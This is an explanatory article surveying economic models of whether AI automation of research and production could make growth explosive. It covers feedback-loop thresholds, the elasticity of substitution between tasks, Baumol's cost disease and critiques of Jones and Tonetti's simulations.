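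With r = 0.32, the estimate for the American economy, the loop gain is only 0.53 even if machines do all the research. A 1% improvement in technology leads to another 0.53%, then 0.28%, and so on, for a total of 2.1%. Trammell and Korinek also find a limited effect in a simpler model where only people produce goods. If r is one third, automating all research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third to a half of the population growth rate, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

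Growth could be much faster during the transition. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. But if production still needed people, the burst of growth would eventually fade, having mostly raised the level of GDP rather than its long-run growth rate.

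Automating production as well makes the loop stronger, because capital's share of output rises and 1 − α falls. If machines did all the research, they would also have to take over about 47% of the tasks that workers do in production to bring the loop gain to 1. If machines took over the same share of tasks in research and production, the threshold would be 65%. Aghion and colleagues' surprising result was that growth could be explosive while people still did many of the tasks.

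They also consider an economy in which machines do all the production and technology keeps improving at a constant rate. Output is then proportional to A · K, and its growth rate is

growth rate of output = growth rate of A + (investment share · A) − depreciation

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year, people invest a quarter of output, each unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Output then grows by 6% a year. After 70 years, technology has doubled and output grows by 16% a year. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output is finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

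### Loops through software, chips and output

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides the economy into four sectors. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so that a given chip can run more AI workers. Chip research increases the computing power that a dollar buys. General research improves the technology of the rest of the economy, and final production makes goods and services, including the chips and other equipment that people invest in.

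The number of AI workers is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the amount spent on chips, so a 1% rise in any of these gives 1% more AI workers. Their number can then grow through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, which increases their number. In the economic loop, they raise output, and the economy buys more computing power to run more of them.

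The threshold again depends on what happens when the number of AI workers rises by 1%. In the table, f_S, f_H, f_A and f_Y are the shares of workers' tasks that AI performs in software research, chip research, general research and final production. The returns to research in the first three are r_S, r_H and r_A.

| Sector | Eventual effect of 1% more AI workers | Further rise in AI workers |
|---|---|---|
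| Software research | Software becomes r_S · f_S % more efficient | r_S · f_S % |
| Chip research | Computing power per dollar rises by r_H · f_H % | r_H · f_H % |
| General research | Technology improves by r_A · f_A %, and output rises by that divided by 0.6 | (r_A / 0.6) · f_A % |
| Final production | Output rises by 0.6 · f_Y % at first, and by f_Y % once capital has grown | f_Y % |

The 0.6 is labour's share of output. It appears in the third row because better technology leads to more capital, as in the simpler model. In the fourth row it cancels out: AI takes over tasks that account for 0.6 · f_Y of output, and the additional capital then multiplies the gain by 1/0.6. Growth is explosive if the four effects add up to more than the original 1%:

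f_Y + r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H + (r_A / 0.6) · f_A > 1

Davidson and colleagues use r_S = 1 for software, r_H = 5 for chips and r_A = 0.32 for general research, in line with the historical estimates for AI algorithms, computer chips and the American economy. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 · f_H + 0.53 · f_A > 1

Suppose AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector. A 1% rise in the number of AI workers then leads to a further rise of 0.15% through software, 0.75% through chips, 0.08% through general research and 0.15% through final production. The total is 1.13%, so the next round is larger than the first. If AI does only 10% of the tasks, the total is 0.75%, and the increases shrink each round until the number of AI workers has risen by about 4% in all.

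### How much automation the condition requires

If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the left-hand side is 7.53 times that share. It passes 1 when the share reaches about 13%, with humans still doing most research and production. The threshold is also low if AI automates only AI research.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
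| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | 100% |
| Final production only | 100% |
| General research only | Not possible |

Chips account for two-thirds of the total because the measured returns to chip research are so high. Automating a given share of chip research contributes five times as much as automating the same share of software research or final production, and more than nine times as much as automating the same share of general research. If humans still did all chip research, AI would need to do 39% of the tasks in the other three sectors.

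With r_S at 1, fully automating software research alone would put the economy exactly on the threshold. Any automation elsewhere would then push it over, but a slightly lower r_S would leave it below. Estimates of r_S fall on both sides of 1, so the model can't be used to determine whether software research could sustain an acceleration by itself. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier article from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, put the probability at about 50%. Forethought gave about 65% for a loop through chip technology alone and 80% for one through chip production alone.

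AI could raise growth permanently even below the threshold. Long-run growth would still depend on population growth, but the feedback loops would amplify it. If AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, people do the remaining 1 − f, and successive rounds of feedback multiply their contribution by 1/(1 − 7.53 · f).

| Share of tasks done by AI | Long-run growth of total output, compared with no AI |
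|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4 times |
| 8% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |
| 12% | 9 times |

This simplified calculation gives slightly more than the doubling that Davidson and colleagues report at 8% automation. The first 4% adds much less to growth than the step from 8% to 12%. If the model is right, an economist who extrapolated from the early effects of AI would therefore underestimate the later ones. The economy also adjusts more slowly the closer it is to the threshold, so it could take a very long time to reach the higher growth rates in the table.

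### From the threshold to a date

Davidson and colleagues simulated several cases with their model, using recent trends in AI progress for the starting values. If AI suddenly takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, output becomes infinite after about six years. If AI takes over 15% of the tasks everywhere, it takes 16 years, and with 20% it takes nine. (One sentence in the May 2026 text swaps these last two dates, but the note to the accompanying figure has them in this order, which is also the one the model implies.)

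An economy further above the threshold does not always reach infinity sooner. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the left-hand side of the condition is 1.33. With 20% automation everywhere, it is 1.51, but the economy reaches infinity three years later. This is probably because software already improves much faster than other technology, so a loop that runs mainly through software takes less time to complete.

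A single-sector example shows why the threshold alone doesn't determine when technology would become infinite. Suppose machines do all the research and their number grows in proportion to technology. If technology initially grows at rate g, it becomes infinite in the model after 1/((λ − β) · g) years, so the date depends on both g and how far λ exceeds β.

| λ | β | r | Years to infinity, starting at 2% a year | Years to infinity, starting at 100% a year |
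|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 150 | 3 |

Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but doubles the time. The initial growth rate matters even more. In the first row, an economy that starts at 2% growth is already on a path to infinity, but a century later it is growing by only 2.5% a year. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that an economy just above the threshold may need many decades to diverge.

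Chan and colleagues made a similar calculation for AI software alone, assuming that AI does all the research. They used the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assumed that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months at first. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. If the same equation continued to hold, progress would become infinitely fast less than two months later. If r were below 1, progress would slow down from the start, so a small difference in r can determine whether progress accelerates extremely fast or not at all.

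AI can also accelerate without a comparable acceleration in GDP. In the six-year case, AI does only 5% of the tasks in final production and general research. The terms for those two sectors imply that output eventually rises by about 0.08% for each 1% rise in the number of AI workers. A thousand times as many AI workers would multiply output by 1.7, and a million times as many would multiply it by 2.9. GDP becomes infinite in this simulation only because the number of AI workers does. If the AI workforce stopped growing after a millionfold increase, the result would be a large level effect, but a smaller one than a century of 2% growth would produce.

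### Automation in the past

The low thresholds depend on σ being 1. A task then keeps the same share of total costs however cheap it becomes, so increasing the output of a few automated tasks can raise total output without limit. If σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do increasingly limit total output. Automating a fixed share of tasks below 100% then cannot make growth explosive, though Davidson and colleagues find that growth may still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

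The history of automation is evidence against σ = 1. Davidson and colleagues take this assumption from Zeira's 1998 model, in which every lasting increase in automation raises both the long-run growth rate and capital's share of income. Machines have been taking over tasks for at least 200 years, from spinning to arithmetic. As Aghion and colleagues point out, growth and capital's share should have risen too, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the 20th century.

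Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested one way to reconcile the model with this record. If people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, the automated share and the growth rate both stay constant. To speed up growth, AI would then have to raise the overall share of automated tasks, not just take over 13% of today's tasks while people move on to new ones. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks could protect human work indefinitely, because machines that matched every human ability could do the new tasks too.

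Past automation may also have differed because it did not feed into the strongest feedback loops. A power loom does not design better power looms, whereas AI can write AI software and help design chips. With Davidson and colleagues' values, the two terms for general research and final production add up to 1.53 times the share of automated tasks, compared with 7.53 times for all four sectors. Even so, the smaller loop should have made growth rise noticeably as machines took over more work, so this difference does not fully explain why past growth was steady.

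### Returns to research by machines

The thresholds also assume that estimates from human research apply to AI research. The estimate for chips, r_H = 5, matters most and may be too high, because it measures progress in transistors per chip rather than in the number of AI workers that a dollar of chips can run. If the number of workers per dollar grows only half as fast as transistors per chip, r_H is 2.5. The next table shows how the threshold changes with different values for software and chips.

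| Returns to research | Share of tasks AI must do in every sector |
|---|---|
| r_S = 1 and r_H = 5 | 13% |
| r_S = 0.4 and r_H = 5 | 14% |
| r_S = 1 and r_H = 2.5 | 20% |
| r_S = 1 and r_H = 1 | 28% |
| r_S = 0.32 and r_H = 0.32 | 46% |

Even if research on software and chips ran into diminishing returns as quickly as research in the whole economy, AI would need to do less than half of all tasks for growth to become explosive. Whether partial automation can produce explosive growth therefore depends much more on σ than on the precise value of r.

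Research by machines could also have higher returns than research by people. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a larger research budget could pay for larger AI systems as well as more of them, while hiring more people only adds separate brains that communicate slowly. Large systems might also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can. Copies of the best model would avoid the decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu found among human researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that r for the American economy would be about 0.6 without that decline. With that value, automating all general research would by itself bring the economy to the threshold.

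AI systems that do research may still need information that only the wider economy can provide, such as how a drug works in patients or how a machine performs in a factory. Trammell and Korinek note that even a large number of brilliant AI systems could then run short of data. Aghion and colleagues expect AI to cope better than people with the growing amount of existing knowledge, but they still expect discoveries to get harder to make because the easiest ones come first.

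*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to measuring research effort as a single quantity, because doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates AI's efficiency, meaning the research it produces per unit of computing power, from its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, better software increases the number of AI workers but doesn't change the shares of tasks that are automated. If better software also enabled AI to do new tasks, the feedback loop would grow stronger over time. But if the remaining tasks required a kind of talent that AI lacked, more copies of it would help little.

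Cunningham and colleagues say future work could extend their model by estimating a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes economic feedback, and by separating research on software, hardware and data. Davidson and colleagues combine estimates from separate studies that use different measures of technology and research effort, so their 13% is more an illustration of how the loops work than a measurement.

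### Investment, adoption and the incentive to innovate

The simulated economy starts with very high investment rates. These bring the dates forward but do not affect the threshold, because the condition does not include the share of output invested. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled every year. Part of the increase comes from better chips, but most of the rest requires more spending. In 2024, information-processing equipment of all kinds accounted for less than 2% of American GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about six years. Investment in computing can therefore grow much faster than the economy for only a few years unless output also accelerates.

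People might save less as they become richer, which would slow the economic loop. Higher returns on saving could make them save either more or less. Trammell and Korinek found that in an economy where machines can replace workers and keep getting better, the saving rate could not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption.

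The simulations also assume that AI takes over every task in software research on a single day, which marks the start of the six years. Research effort jumps that day because AI workers far outnumber the people they replace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. If companies instead adopt AI over a decade, research effort rises more gradually, and readers cannot treat the simulated dates as years from today.

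Companies also need a reason to pay for the research. In models like those of Aghion and Howitt, an innovator earns profits until someone else invents something better. If AI made inventions arrive very quickly, each would be profitable only briefly, and companies might cut back on research even though they could afford much more of it. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which innovation takes two steps, one by machines and one by people. Speeding up the machines' step makes the people's step less profitable, and growth can fall. Davidson and colleagues use a model in the tradition of Jones, in which the main limit on growth is a shortage of research effort, so adding AI researchers has a much larger effect.

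### Delays and physical limits

The equations must fail before the date at which they predict infinite output, so the important question is how much output grows before they do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares them with exponential equations, which often describe the start of a process well even though the process later levels off. An equation that reaches infinity might fit for only a short time and still describe an enormous improvement.

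Ord argues that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed to complete one round of the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI takes a year to build the next, AI's capabilities will still be finite after any number of years, even if the improvements get larger every time. But suppose every improvement is the same size, and the first takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. Infinitely many improvements would then fit into two years.

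Davidson and colleagues use continuous equations, so new output can buy chips and those chips can contribute to research without any minimum delay. But according to Chan and colleagues, training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. This is a particular problem for the low thresholds, because the loop through chips contributes most to them but is probably one of the slowest. Delays limit how many rounds of the loop can happen in a given time, even though they don't weaken each round, so a six-year timeline looks much less secure than the result that growth could accelerate.

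Growth can speed up a great deal without reaching infinity in finite time. In Ord's example, the yearly increase in the level of technology, A, is proportional to A · log(A), which produces a Type I explosion. The usual idea production function cannot produce this path because it raises A to a fixed power, which allows only slowing growth, constant growth or growth that reaches infinity in finite time. With so little evidence about research that grows this fast, economists have no strong reason to rule out paths between the last two.

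*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the standard equations also don't show how uncertain the date is, how a delay in deploying AI would change it, or how early an observer could distinguish an acceleration from steady exponential growth.

Diminishing returns must also get worse at some point. Chan and colleagues expect r for AI to fall below 1 eventually, because computing and physics limit how efficient software and chips can be. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

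Land and natural resources may slow growth long before they stop it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the production, technology improves at a constant rate and land receives 5% of income. Growth no longer accelerates, but it settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital receives a third of income. If machines also did all the research, the loop gain would be 0.32/0.05, or 6.4, so land would not prevent an acceleration as long as its share stayed at 5%. That share would rise if land or energy became a bottleneck. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, which leaves room for about 12 doublings of energy use. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that limit in about 12 years.

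## How tasks that resist automation limit the acceleration

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, growth can become explosive when AI does as little as 13% of the work. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call weak links, limit total output however well machines do the rest. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI may well accelerate growth, but that weak links delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

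### Two tasks and Baumol's cost disease

Suppose that building houses consists of two tasks, design and construction, which each account for half of spending. With σ = 0.5, the number of houses is

Y = 1 / (0.5/D + 0.5/C)

where D is the output of design and C the output of construction. Both start at 100, and then only design improves.

| Design | Construction | Houses | Design's share of spending |
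|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 9% |
| Infinite | 100 | 200 | 0% |

Infinitely productive designers would only double the number of houses, because somebody would still have to build them. If the elasticity of substitution σ were 1, output would be Y = √(D · C), and infinite design would produce infinitely many houses.

The last column shows an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. As design gets cheaper, builders use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it, so construction's share rises. This shift slows growth because the total's growth rate is the average of the two tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. If design grows by 10% a year and construction by 1%, the total grows by 5.5% when spending is split equally, but by only 1.8% once design's share has fallen to 9%, even though neither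 task has slowed down.

The same process can raise the pay of people who do the remaining tasks. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, also argues that automation could be good for workers because of bottlenecks and falling prices.

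### Evidence on how easily tasks replace one another

We can tell whether σ is above or below 1 by looking at spending on an input that has become much cheaper. Its share of spending rises if it can easily replace other inputs (σ > 1) and falls, as it does for design in the example, if it can't (σ < 1).

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that a computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of American business income that went to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0%. This suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1.

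In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) tested whether economic data showed signs that growth was about to explode. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The falling income share of computers, which Jones and Tonetti took from official data published in December 2024, also suggests this. But those data predate most of the boom in AI spending. They also describe computers that needed people to do the other tasks, so they cannot show what would happen if machines could do those tasks as well.

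Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because firms can also replace labour by giving machines new tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

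### What infinitely productive software would add to GDP

A short formula gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. When σ is below 1, output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks. Each group's share of that sum equals its share of spending. If software accounts for a share s, then the sum today, measured relative to its current value, is

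s + (1 − s) = 1

The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the software term shrinks to zero when software becomes infinitely productive. Only 1 − s remains. Reversing the exponent gives

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If a task accounts for a small share s of GDP, making its output free and unlimited raises GDP by roughly s · σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, the gain equals s. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so at that elasticity free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%.

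Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume it earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. If cognitive work became infinitely productive, GDP would then rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (their text has 18%).

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
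| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Charles Jones published a version of his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the journal's managing editor, reports one of the essay's calculations. In that calculation, cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19%, which matches the table's result for σ = 0.2.

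These gains are level effects, and the formula probably understates them, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. People whose work AI had taken over could move to those tasks and raise their output. Suppose wages for cognitive work, wages for physical work and income from capital are each a third of GDP, and all the cognitive workers move to physical tasks and do them as well as the people already there. At σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by 48% instead of 19%. Few cognitive workers would do physical tasks that well, so the true figure is probably between the two. Over time, people would also invest part of the additional income, which would raise output further.

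### Automation and American growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used the same kind of model to estimate how much past growth depended on automation. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm hands a task to machines at the moment when both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, as machines go on improving faster than people. TFP growth is then

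baseline growth + capital's share of income · (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers people's own improvement at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, it was at most −0.1% a year. Capital received 35% of income on average, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Together these figures account for TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

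They then asked what would have happened if, after 1950, firms had used better machines only for tasks that machines already did. The machines would still have improved at their historical rate. But Baumol's cost disease would have reduced capital's share of income to almost nothing, when in fact it rose to 42%. TFP growth would have been about one percentage point a year lower, a reduction of at least 87%.

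The loss is smaller for individual industries. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers. One reason is that lost growth has had less time to accumulate since 1987 than since 1950.

The measure of automation is the weakest part of the calculation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks essential to each industry throughout the period and to judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

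If the true rate was only half as high, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and automation explains almost none of the growth. The share of lost growth also varies with σ, from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that using ChatGPT was the main weakness in their results. The estimate of 87% is therefore very uncertain, although the spread of machines to new tasks plausibly contributed a lot to past growth.

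### Two simulations of future growth

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, which produces ideas. Ideas make people slightly better at their tasks and machines much better, so machines gradually take over more work. This raises output, which pays for more research. The idea production function has λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is about a third, close to the estimate for the American economy.

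In one simulation where AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In the other simulation, AI is a break with the past, and machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020, and actual growth since then has averaged well below 4.2%, so its dates are best read as time since such a break, with 2030 meaning ten years after it.

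For each simulation, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last tasks to be automated:

| Tasks that need people | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth if AI continues the past |
|---|---|---|
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explosive |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Settles at about 36% | 19% a year |
| 3% forever | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve |

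If AI continues past trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth accelerates in all of them, and the last few tasks left to humans make a visible difference only once machines do nearly everything else.

The projections have changed with each version of the work. The January version put income in 2060 at 19% above the old trend, and the March version put it at 13%. In May, Charles Jones presented slides with newer simulations. If AI continues past trends, growth is slightly higher than in the March paper. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers, a scenario Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth eventually reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and reports that a later version of the paper sets σ at 0.2. A lower σ should by itself slow growth,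 so other changes to the model must have more than offset it.

### The slow approach to 19% growth

It may seem odd that growth in the first simulation is heading for 19% a year but has reached only 2.5% after 55 years. The explanation lies in the loop gain, the further percentage rise in output that each 1% rise eventually causes. Jones and Tonetti call it Φ (phi, a different quantity from the φ in the idea production function). In their model,

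Φ = r · (θ_L + θ_K · k/(1 − k))

where θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which 1% more ideas raise the productivity of people and machines, and k is capital's long-run share of income. With r = 1/3, θ_L = 0.5, θ_K = 4.13 and k = 0.36, Φ is 0.95. The feedback is just too weak to sustain itself, but it greatly amplifies population growth, n:

long-run growth of income per person = Φ · n / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 · 1% / 0.05 = 19%

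The equations also imply how quickly growth gets there. If capital's share is already constant, the growth rate of income, g, itself changes at a rate of

n − g · (1/Φ − 1)

When n is 1% and g is 2%, the growth rate rises by 0.9% of itself a year, so growth of 2% becomes 2.02% after a year. At this pace it takes about 80 years to reach 4% and 225 years to reach 10%. The growth rate can never rise by more than 1% of itself a year, because only population growth raises it below the explosive threshold. In the full simulation, the growth rate rises even more slowly at first.

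A forecast of 19% long-run growth would be meaningless because the result is extremely sensitive to Φ. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9% a year. If capital's share settled at 38% instead of 36%, Φ would pass 1 and growth would be explosive. Jones and Tonetti found that Φ was above 1 in their January version, yet the path over the next few decades hardly changed between the two versions. The slow start is therefore much more robust than the long-run result.

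In the second simulation, Φ is 2.06, well above the threshold. A rough formula predicts that an economy with that much feedback and initial growth of 4.2% would reach infinite income after 23 years. In the simulation it takes about 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

### Weak links in research

Research also consists of many tasks. A computer can invert a large matrix almost instantly, but as Charles Jones points out, people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies cost shares to the idea production function and suggests that bottlenecks may limit the effect of AI on growth even when it automates research.

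The formula for software shows how strong this limit could be. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of research costs, research effort would rise by a factor of 2^(0.3/0.7), or 1.35, with σ = 0.3. That is no more than seven years of normal growth in American research effort. Diminishing returns to research make the effect on technology even smaller. The table uses r = 0.32 and counts only the direct effect, excluding any feedback from output to research.

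| Share of research costs that AI eliminates | Research effort | Level of technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 times | 1.10 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 1.9 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) were 0.3, even AI that did 99% of research infinitely well would produce a smaller gain than a tenfold increase in all research inputs. Nobody has measured σ directly, but Growiec and his co-authors estimated an elasticity of 0.7–0.8 between research equipment and research labour. If σ were 0.75, eliminating half of research costs would multiply research effort by eight and technology by 1.9. The limit is therefore very strong at 0.3 and much weaker at 0.75, even though tasks are essential in both cases.

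The formula also assumes that the human tasks stay as they are. Researchers who no longer had to write code or read papers could spend that time choosing hypotheses, which would relieve part of the bottleneck. The extra time would not help with other weak links, such as clinical trials or the computing power for AI experiments.

### How quickly machines must take over the remaining tasks

Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors found that growth can become explosive even with σ below 1 if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations show roughly how fast this has to be. If x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and capital's share of income is constant, then

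growth of income per person = human improvement + x/(1 − σ)

Automation raises output here because it frees people for the remaining tasks. When machines take over half the human tasks, each task left can have twice as many workers. The formula leaves out other influences on productivity, which Jones and Tonetti estimate have been slightly negative. The table assumes σ = 0.3 and that people become 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

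| Growth of income per person | Human tasks taken over each year (x) | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3.4 years |

If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, growth is constant. For growth to keep rising, that percentage must keep rising too. Income can become infinite by a certain date only if machines have taken over essentially all human tasks by then. Machines must also become productive enough to do the additional work, or capital itself would become scarce.

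By ChatGPT's estimates, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the share done by people halved about every 40 years. To sustain 30% growth, that share would have to halve 12 times as fast, which is demanding but not absurd. After 20 years at that rate, people would do about 0.3% of tasks.

The bottleneck may encourage faster automation. As other tasks get cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to the tasks that people still do, so a machine that can do one of them becomes more valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines improve by accumulating data. When one task can't easily substitute for another, firms in the model direct more capital to the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. Capital's share of income rises because the spread of automation raises it more than Baumol's cost disease lowers it.

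If machines can never do some essential tasks, automating the others faster raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain when machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people keep doing the other 5%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output by their formula rises to 3.6 times its original level, or more if workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They suggest some tasks that may need people for at least several decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport.

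Growth would have to slow in this way only if an essential task were impossible to automate with any amount of computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines physical tasks that are necessary for output to grow indefinitely. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than chess or mathematics, though easier for people. If computing power is limited, tasks that take a very large amount of it to automate will still employ people. If computing power grows without limit, people remain necessary only if at least one of these tasks would take infinite computing power to automate.

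### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

Jones and Tonetti's simulations are based on 70 years of data from a period when machines took over one kind of task at a time. Bayesian Investor argues that this makes them a poor guide to AI, because modern systems can transfer what they learn from one task to another. The data for individual industries also end between 2017 and 2021, before most of the recent progress in AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and expects annual growth to be at least 30% by 2040.

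In the model, this disagreement is mainly about x. An AI system that could do any cognitive task, combined with robots that could do any physical one, would automate the last 19% of tasks far faster than the historical 1.7% a year. Progress on cognitive tasks makes a break with the past more plausible than it was at the end of the data period, but that progress is weaker evidence about physical work. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robot electricians would also have to deal with unfamiliar buildings, and factories would have to build millions of these robots.

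Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is correct for weak links such as robots and chips, whose supply can grow along with output. The argument is less convincing for energy, which Bayesian Investor expects to remain one of the limits, and for land, which AI cannot create, as Conversable Economist points out. If energy and land were essential and their supply grew slowly, Baumol's cost disease would apply to them as it does to human work, and σ would still determine how much they held back growth.

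In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same percentage, when real companies have strong incentives to direct research at bottlenecks. If electricians became the main limit on growth, investors would put more money into robots that could do electrical work. Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that improves AI faster than other technology. Davidson and his co-authors do separate software and chips from other technology, but they set σ to 1.

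According to Coey, AI may also change values that the model treats as fixed. AI that helps scientists find and combine existing ideas could lower β, and better choices about which hypotheses to test could raise λ. Either change would raise r and strengthen the feedback. Lowering β from 3 to 2.8 would raise Φ from 0.95 to 1.02, although growth that close to the threshold would accelerate slowly.

Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers, which companies could expand by investing in AI. If these workers could do the bottleneck tasks, the slow growth of the human workforce would no longer hold back output. Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. People often work with AI, so better AI could make them more productive at tasks it cannot do by itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people become only 0.5% more productive each year, a figure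 they chose by judgement. If AI assistance raised that to 3%, growth would eventually settle at about 3%, even if machines could never do the last tasks on their own.

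## Whether AI is already speeding up research

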